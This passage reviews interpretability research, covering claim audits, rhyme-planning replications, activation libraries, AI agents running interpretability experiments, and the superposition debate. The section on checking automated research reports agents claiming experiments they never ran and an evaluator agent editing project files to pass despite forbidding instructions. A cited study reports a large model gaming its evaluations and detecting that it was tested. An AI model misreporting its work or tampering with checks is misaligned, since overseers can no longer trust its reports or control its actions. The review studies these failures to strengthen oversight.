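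This does not refute the laws, because the analysis plots loss against time instead of compute, and OpenAI changed its models and methods over that time. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and began using much more compute. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz also reports concerns that the small amount of test data, or a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, may have distorted the trend, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. To test a scaling law on these models, researchers would need to know how much compute each one used and which methods had changed.

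### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is an attempt to explain why networks learn in distinct stages. It starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can give the same outputs. A solution that leaves the weights a lot of freedom is simple in this sense, even if the network has billions of weights. The theory measures complexity by a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. For n training examples, it compares solutions by

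F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss and a lower F is better. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.48 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples the simple solution has the lower F, but with 10,000 the complex one does. The switch comes at about 6,600 examples.

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on a tiny network designed to show superposition. The theory predicted which arrangements of features would be favoured as the number of examples grew. In ordinary training, the network also moved through such arrangements, from simple ones with high loss to complex ones with low loss. This is encouraging, but the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Ordinary training follows a single path through these settings, so researchers still have to show that the theory predicts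 the stages of training in large models.

### Objections to a general theory

Sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that networks became so successful only recently, that experiments on them are easy to run, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. A harder objection is that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than a language model. The reply is that theories of single components can be useful before anyone can explain a whole model. The rules for choosing learning rates support this, but they are much weaker evidence that the same approach will eventually explain what a model's features mean.

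Others argue that researchers really need a theory of data, since networks learn whatever structure their data contain. Simon and colleagues agree that such a theory is necessary, but say researchers would still have to explain how a network finds that structure. Another objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers should study networks at several levels, and that mechanistic interpretability can connect the mathematics of training with a model's goals and personality.

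A last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory. That prediction looks less safe now that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They also replied that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves, whoever finds it.

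## Audits and replications of published studies

A published explanation of a network can have faults that its own experiments don't reveal. It may be worded more strongly than the method can support, it may depend on an unstated assumption, or the result may not appear in other models. Researchers have started to check published studies for all three faults.

### Wording that outruns the method

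In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues reported a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers. They scored each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder of association (1), intervention (2) and counterfactual (3). Among methods, a linear probe scored 1, activation patching 2 and causal scrubbing 3. For wording, "correlates with" scored 1, "mediates" 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" 3. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method. For example, the claim that a model "encodes" tense would have a gap of two if the method was a linear probe.

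Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, and 23 of those had a gap of two. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and scored them using human-written definitions. The researchers had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 16% needed corrections, mostly to the claim's location in the paper. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rescored all 186 claims. The share of claims found to have a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found only 42% with a fixed prompt. This spread is wider than the study's confidence interval of 44–63%, which accounts for the choice of papers but not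 the choice of scorer.

A bigger problem is how to interpret the wording of the claims. The coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors, "X encodes Y" is a claim about association. Some of the gaps disappear on that weaker reading. The coders also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", although their notes recorded an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap.

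A gap does not mean that a finding is wrong. The audit counted one paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm as too strong, yet several groups had replicated the paper's results. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figures as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. The audit is better evidence that readers can't tell from the verbs papers usually use what a study has established.

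### Assumptions that authors leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the conditions that must hold before a result supports a causal claim. A patching result, for instance, supports one only if the patch doesn't open a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often assume that an SAE finds the network's own features rather than one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that casts doubt on this assumption, in which Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

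The main audit covers 10 deliberately chosen papers, coded by one person. In an extension covering 30 papers, two people worked only from abstracts and basic details such as venue and year.

None of the 10 papers had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so in part. In the extension, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. They also report that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether the paper has one, so this finding adds almost nothing to the result from the first 10.

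At least one of Lin and Liu's codes also looks too harsh. They found no test in Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects that could have counted against its claims. But Wang and colleagues had tested whether their circuit was complete and found that it was not. Completeness is one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu wanted them to state. The audit shows that authors rarely list their assumptions under a heading, not that they never test them.

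### Testing Claude's rhyme planning on other models

Replications can reveal problems that no audit of wording would find. A recent example concerns Lindsey and colleagues' work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time.

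Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The study splits the original result into three claims:

| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Yes | Yes, in all seven combinations |
| That position is the line break | Yes | No, it was at or next to the last token before the rhyme word |
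| Features for the rhyme word are active at the line break | In about half the poems | No more than elsewhere in the poem |

Even the first claim held only weakly. The new word became likely enough to change the text in just two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their largest effect on the last token, though that effect was much smaller. A peak at a single position may therefore show only where the next word is easiest to influence.

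These prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also had models write the whole line while steering them at the line break. On Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme stayed the same, as in "Around the town, she went about."

With steering, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of the steered lines counted as successes only because they repeated "around". Among lines without that word, the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

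Jacopin may have tested the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from the model's answer, while Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words, which could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin also ran a test that did not rely on features, copying the full activation at the line break, at every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copied activation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. This is the study's most convincing negative result, but it covers only Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B did not rhyme reliably enough to test.

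In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Under their definition, a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Ameisen also worked on the original Haiku study, so this paper is an extension and not a fully independent check. It does not refute the finding about Haiku, which is probably a far larger model.

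In one task, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the likely next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, so the models that succeeded used those features. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

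Simple planning seems to grow with model size, but neither study found the full Haiku result in an open model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because Haiku and its transcoder are private.

### Details that replications need

Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered Haiku. In Jacopin's experiments, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one combination, swapping the added feature for another raised the largest effect from 3.5 times the word's normal probability to 33,860 times. The resulting probability was still only 0.009, so the ratio can be huge even when the change hardly affects the text.

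Jacopin also found a mistake in the code for one of his earlier studies. The code read activations from the wrong point in the network, which made three rhyme features appear active at the last token. All three were exactly zero at the correct point.

Circuit studies are also difficult because a component's measured effect can vary greatly between inputs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, methods for finding circuits amplify this variation. Automatically re-running studies could catch some errors, but *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports that code often fails to run, for example because software packages are missing.

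### Three proposals for standards

Psychologists responded to their replication crisis with reforms such as pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Interpretability researchers have proposed several reforms that differ in what they would require of authors.

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose their assumptions. Authors would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would list each assumption and the evidence for it in a numbered section, and either test it or say what result would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the rhyming study, one assumption might be that steering at the line break changes a plan rather than just pushing a word into the output. Joshi and colleagues have a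 similar checklist, in which authors also name the explanations they haven't ruled out and the models and tasks their claim covers.

Lee and colleagues ask for results as well as disclosure. They want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An author would have to say what would disprove an explanation, find the same mechanism again on repeated runs and unfamiliar data, and use it to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. They score four families of methods:

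| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts chosen by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

SAEs score badly on reproducibility partly because their features can depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that was found in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. But they give no scoring procedure, and their table leaves out activation patching. The table's "yes" for probing also seems to conflict with their demand that results hold on unfamiliar data, since Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes can fail when the data change. Scoring whole methods may be a mistake, because falsifiability depends on the claim. An attention pattern alone proves little, but Wang and colleagues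 used attention patterns to form a hypothesis about name-copying heads that their next experiment could have refuted.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shared platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and failed or unfinished experiments at any time, including after publication. Authors would share their experiments and link each claim to the results and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark every claim that depended on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Users would also debate and revise guidelines for good experiments.

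The main example Lan and colleagues give for their platform is a dispute over how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, reached contradictory conclusions. A third, from 2025, found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. Ordinary publication settled this dispute, so the example shows at most that a platform might have settled it sooner. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform depends on active users and has none yet.

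Anyone trying to repeat the rhyming experiment would have benefited most from a list of steering strengths and starting probabilities. Lin and Liu don't ask for these in their protocol. Lan and colleagues' proposal would be more likely to provide them, because authors would share the experiments themselves. Lan and colleagues also cite a precedent from biology, a standard called MIAME. It sets the minimum that researchers must report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

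### The case against heavy standards

One objection to strict standards is that the field is too young to know which rules are good. Strict rules could discourage new methods, and authors could satisfy them with stock paragraphs that nobody reads. Lan and colleagues agree that free exploration was right for a new field, and propose only minimal guidelines that researchers can revise or remove. Lin and Liu reply that they ask authors only to state what their experiments already assume, and that reviewers should not accept boilerplate. Their protocol exempts papers that make no causal claims, so an author could avoid it by replacing "mediates" with "is associated with", though the weaker claim would be an improvement in some papers.

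Jacopin's study shows the value and limits of fixing rules in advance. Jacopin set the criteria for the main experiments before running them, which made it harder to explain away the negative results. But one criterion was unsuitable for common words, and the planned measure of success counted lines as successes even if they merely repeated the added word. An unplanned recount exposed this. A rule allowing only planned analyses would have prevented the recount, but a rule requiring authors to label unplanned analyses, as Jacopin did, would have allowed it.

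Some standards also take much more work to meet than others. Reporting a steering strength takes one line, but repeating an experiment on several models can take months and may be impossible for a small team. It seems reasonable to require the most demanding checks mainly for claims that other people will rely on, such as a claim that a model is safe to deploy, and to let exploratory papers present their findings as hypotheses. None of these proposals has been tried on a large scale, so it is unknown how much even the easier rules would slow research.

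## Shared tools and experiments run by AI agents

Many researchers record and edit activations with shared libraries instead of writing their own code. Their choice of library affects which models they can study, which parts they can change and how many experiments they can run. A software bug can also produce a false finding, as when Jacopin's code read activations from the wrong point in the network.

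### Libraries for recording and editing activations

These libraries attach hooks to a model. A hook is code that runs whenever the model computes a particular value and can save or replace that value. To patch one head from the Eiffel prompt into the Colosseum prompt, a researcher hooks the head's output, saves it during the first run and writes it over the matching value in the second.

TransformerLens, a popular library, used to reimplement every model it supported. This let the same experiment code run on all of them, but each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any difference from the original model could cause errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a version that keeps the original model code and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. This version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

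Upgrading to version 3.0 can change the numbers that an old script records. Earlier versions simplified a model's weights on loading, which preserves its predictions but alters some intermediate activations. Version 3.0 simplifies the weights only if the researcher asks it to.

NNsight records and edits a model's activations. It can turn an experiment into a graph of operations and send the graph to a remote server, which runs it on a model that is already loaded. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides such servers. According to NDIF, most interpretability research uses models far less capable than the best open ones, and a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is difficult for many researchers to work with.

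Some behaviours may appear only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues, which found that a model with 750 billion parameters gamed its evaluations and that another with a trillion could tell it was being evaluated. The study did not find the same in smaller models. vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM, software for running language models quickly. It ran three lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter model, using 371 examples, in under five minutes.

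In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the plugin was 8 times as fast as standard code and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. Its developers ran the test on the computers they had tuned the plugin for, and they expect a new version of NNsight to be about as fast on a single machine. The plugin handles only the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to patch a single attention head has to extend it or use a slower library.

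*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes another fast library, with 34 standard places to read or change activations. Lin compared its outputs with those of other libraries on more than 50 models and found several errors in the others. Important results are therefore worth repeating in a second library.

### Shared features and closed models

Training SAEs for a whole model is too expensive for most groups, so some companies publish theirs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and some have a million. For certain settings, it includes several copies trained from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a feature appears in more than one. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes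 of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's announcement.

Even this release limits what others can test, because it includes cross-layer transcoders, the kind used to trace Claude's answer about Dallas, only for the two smallest models. For the larger ones, researchers have to use single-layer transcoders or train their own cross-layer transcoders. The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers in the model.

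Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature, read its description and see text that activates it. It also displays attribution graphs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Haiku and others for the open model Gemma 2 2B. Readers can test the Gemma graphs by downloading the model and intervening on its features, but they cannot run the experiments behind the Haiku graphs.

Outsiders can usually only send a closed model prompts and read its answers. This lets them test some predictions, such as whether a model will make mistakes on a certain kind of sentence. They could ask Haiku for state capitals, but they could not swap its Texas features for California features to see whether it answers "Sacramento". They also cannot train a probe, copy activations between prompts, or compare the model with earlier checkpoints. A company could let outsiders send in experiments without handing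 over the weights, as NNsight does, but it would still have to decide which activations to reveal.

### How an agent investigates a feature

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly and choose its next step based on the results. An early example in interpretability was MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study computer vision models. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAIA gave a vision-language model tools for finding and creating images, which the model used to design experiments and revise its explanations.

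SAGE does something similar for SAE and transcoder features. GPT-5 carries out the reasoning at every stage:

1. It reads the ten texts that activate the feature most and writes several explanations, including at least one about what should not activate it. Han and colleagues give the number of explanations as four in one place and ten in another.
2. For each explanation, it writes a sentence to test it.
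3. The system runs the sentence through the model and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or writes another test if the result is puzzling.
5. It checks for gaps in the evidence, then combines the accepted explanations into a description.

Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3 4B as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found zero activation on both, and narrowed the description to "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in computer code, SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, so the final description excludes ordinary locks.

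Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's one-pass descriptions on ten features from each of 12 layers, across three models. In the first test, a language model wrote new sentences from each description. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best original example. The average success rate was 59% for SAGE and 30% for Neuronpedia. In the second test, a language model used each description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.71 for SAGE, a smaller improvement over Neuronpedia's 0.64.

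The first test favours SAGE, because the agent has already practised writing sentences that activate the feature. The second test is a better check of the description's accuracy, and SAGE's gain on it was small. SAGE also used far more computation than a one-pass description, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from testing explanations and how much from the extra computation.

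### When an agent already knows the answer

Explaining an attention head requires more than finding text that activates it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The model could use the logit lens, patch activations, inspect attention patterns and write its own prompts. In each round it interpreted the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component.

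GPT-5 then judged whether Claude's descriptions matched those in the original papers. They often did, but Claude did not consistently do better on this measure when it acted as an agent and chose its own experiments than when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

Matching the published answer is also weak evidence of good research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. This recall was easy to miss during the experiments because Claude did not mention recognising the task and usually described the heads in its own words.

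One experiment mixed real results with shuffled ones to test whether Claude was using the evidence at all. Claude's accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results had more than 70% of the weight, so it was not working from memory alone. At lower weights, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or filled in what it remembered.

The published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study of Pythia 160M had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Grading the agent on agreement with the earlier study would have penalised it for noticing the discrepancy.

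### Checking automated research

An agent's report alone may not show whether the agent ran the experiments it describes. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan describes an agent that claimed to have validated a circuit, when its code only checked that each component was on a list the agent had been given. Other agents claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in their code.

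Tan is also an author of *The Story is Not the Science*, which introduced MechEvalAgent in February 2026. This agent runs a project's code as well as reading its report, and it checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session of the same model gets the same results from the plan and code without seeing the report.
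- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

The researchers tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated known results, and the other half explored open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

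An item counted as failed if it failed in any of three evaluations, and some items were minor, such as unnecessary repetition in the code, so these figures do not mean that most of the findings were false. Other failures were serious. One agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis about indirect objects, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Removing another agent's circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing a random one. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One of the human projects lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper.

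Human evaluators using the same checklist as MechEvalAgent found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the humans had missed. The full version agreed with the humans over 80% of the time, while versions that could not run the code, or could not see it, agreed only about 45% of the time on average. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and only one was assigned to each project, so an independent group should check the 51 extra problems.

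MechEvalAgent needs supervision as well. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. After the researchers restricted its access to the files, it still sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly.

### How good is an agent's research judgement?

In these studies, agents designed sensible experiments but sometimes drew conclusions that the results did not support. Haklay and colleagues describe how Claude wrote new prompts to test how far a head's role extended. One prompt replaced giving a drink with talking, and another replaced the two people with a company and a client. The one-pass version could not run such tests, but a score based on published answers does not count them in the agent's favor.

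Models did much worse when they had to judge ideas without running anything. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked them to choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing, and picking the best of several models inflates the score. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

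The human evaluators also made mistakes. They criticised one agent for switching to a different model without justification, but its code switched only if the first model failed to load.

An agent investigating an SAE feature gets a measured activation after every test, so it can quickly discover that a description is wrong. It gets no such feedback when deciding whether the explanation is important or whether the evidence justifies a causal claim. This suggests using agents to run many experiments while people check the agents' conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* proposes a similar division for reviewing research, in which agents rerun the code and people judge a project's novelty and framing.

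### False positives from thousands of tests

When experiments take little time and compute, agents can test far more hypotheses, most of which may be wrong. Suppose an agent tests 10,000 explanations, of which 200 are correct. If the test passes 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, 160 correct and 490 wrong explanations pass, so about three-quarters of those that pass are wrong. Repeating the test on all 650 with independent data would leave about 128 correct and 25 wrong.

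Revising an explanation until it passes has a similar effect. If each wrong version has an independent 5% chance of passing, an agent that tries 14 wrong versions has about an even chance of accepting one. Reporting the best of several runs of the whole analysis can also mislead. Haklay and colleagues scored how well their agent grouped heads with similar functions, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a task about acronyms, its best run scored 0.30, above the human experts' 0.16, but its average was −0.02.

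To correct for repeated testing, researchers need to know how many hypotheses an agent tried. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) therefore keeps a running count of them. The final test should use examples the agent has not seen, because the agent may have fitted its explanation to the earlier ones.

Running an experiment on new examples will not expose an error that affects every run, such as a library reading the wrong activation or code testing something other than what the agent claims. To find such an error, someone has to inspect the code and repeat the experiment with different software.

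## Where the evidence conflicts: can single neurons be understood?

SAGE describes features from SAEs and transcoders, which researchers began training largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had described this neuron in 2020 argued that they had misread it.

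### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and found many neurons they could understand. Some, for example, responded to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

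A neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues decided that these had nothing in common, because feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a neuron responds strongly, produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Circuits made of these neurons are hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

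A circuit elsewhere in the network suggested why polysemantic neurons might exist. One neuron detected cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron in the next layer. The car signal went to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers proposed that this saved space, since a later layer could still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appeared together. This was the original example of superposition. The proposal requires later neurons that recover the separate signals, but the researchers did not show any.

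### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether training would ever produce such an arrangement. They invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what each network had to store. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the originals:

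h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A network with one hidden number for two features can devote the number to the first feature, with W = (1, 0), or share it between both, with W = (1, −1). Under sharing, with b = 0, the input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and a raw output of (0.8, −0.8). ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the network returns the correct answer. It also rebuilds (0, 0.6) correctly. Sharing fails only when both features are active, as with the input (0.8, 0.6), which gives h = 0.2 and an output of (0.2, 0).

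If both features matter equally and each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the average errors are

one feature only: p/3 − p²/4

shared: p²/3

where the first option fills in the missing feature with its average value. When both features are always active, the errors are 0.083 and 0.333, so sharing is worse. When each is active 10% of the time, they are 0.031 and 0.003, and sharing is about nine times better. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switched sharply between such arrangements, much as their theory predicted. With five features and two hidden numbers, networks kept only the two most important features when features were always active, but represented all five when features were sparse. Without the ReLU, superposition never paid off.

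These experiments show that training can produce superposition and when it helps. They are much weaker evidence about InceptionV1 or a language model, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise. The features in the basic experiments were independent, so a network had no related concepts to group together. The hidden numbers h also don't pass through a nonlinear function, so they are more like a residual stream than like MLP neurons. However, the researchers did get small networks to compute absolute values in superposition.

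The hypothesis nevertheless gave researchers a reason to look beyond single neurons, because if a network stores features as overlapping directions, a dictionary with more entries than the network has neurons might separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both made this argument for SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) then applied SAEs to the early layers of the original vision model. The SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps left by the single neurons, which suggests that some of the network's features lie along combinations of neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features, but this is less informative, because an SAE with enough features can also split a neuron with one broad meaning into several narrower features.

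### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata, who was second author on *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its main examples. In the car circuit, according to the essay, no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons as a car. If so, the network was not storing a car feature there for later use. Cammarata never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of none published by anyone else.

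A later interpretation of neuron 4e:55 contradicts the 2020 account. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping the size and training data the same but adding architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. According to the essay, this was because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their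 neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

That is the best evidence in the essay, because the result could have supported the superposition hypothesis and seems to contradict it. But it applies to the improved architecture, and legible neurons there don't prove that the old network's neurons were legible too. Cammarata retrained the old design, followed its least legible neurons as they developed, and reports that they spread into neighbouring concepts. The percentages also depend on someone's judgement that a neuron makes sense. Such judgements need a baseline, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in 82% of the example sets for random directions in BERT.

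Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one feature and then comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. But Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function.

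### Three ways the claim could have failed

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provided the technical evidence in November. Cammarata is one of the authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or experts. They named three results that would have shown neurons to be the wrong unit:

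- Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions would be meaningful.
- Neurons might respond strongly to such varied inputs that no short description covers them.
- Descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron activates.

For the first, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, and the language-modelling loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the ones people can describe best. However, a network could depend only on strong activations and still use each neuron for ten unrelated things, so this test alone is weak evidence about how many roles a neuron has.

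Whether 2.9% is small also depends on the comparison. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, training a model with about 56% of the compute would also raise its loss by 2.9%. The weak activations therefore matter, although the ablated model is still a good language model.

Tigges and colleagues studied the roles of neurons by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouping the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal effect than the rest, but some were "genuinely polysemantic". Tracing these connections is more informative than reading a neuron's top examples, because the neuron may play the same role for two inputs that look unrelated.

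For the last possibility, research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron activates in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace strong activations with values simulated from the description | The most damage that such a replacement could repair | 73% repaired |
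| Write text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger activations than any in the text |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because a description as vague as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most random text. Near misses, such as passages about other shipwrecks, would be harder. The simulation test is better because the simulated values replace the neuron's activations inside the model and have to serve the same function. Leo Gao's proposed standard for a full explanation is similar, but it requires replacing all of a network's activations, not just a neuron's strongest ones.

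### Larger models use more neurons

All of the sparsity figures in that study come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

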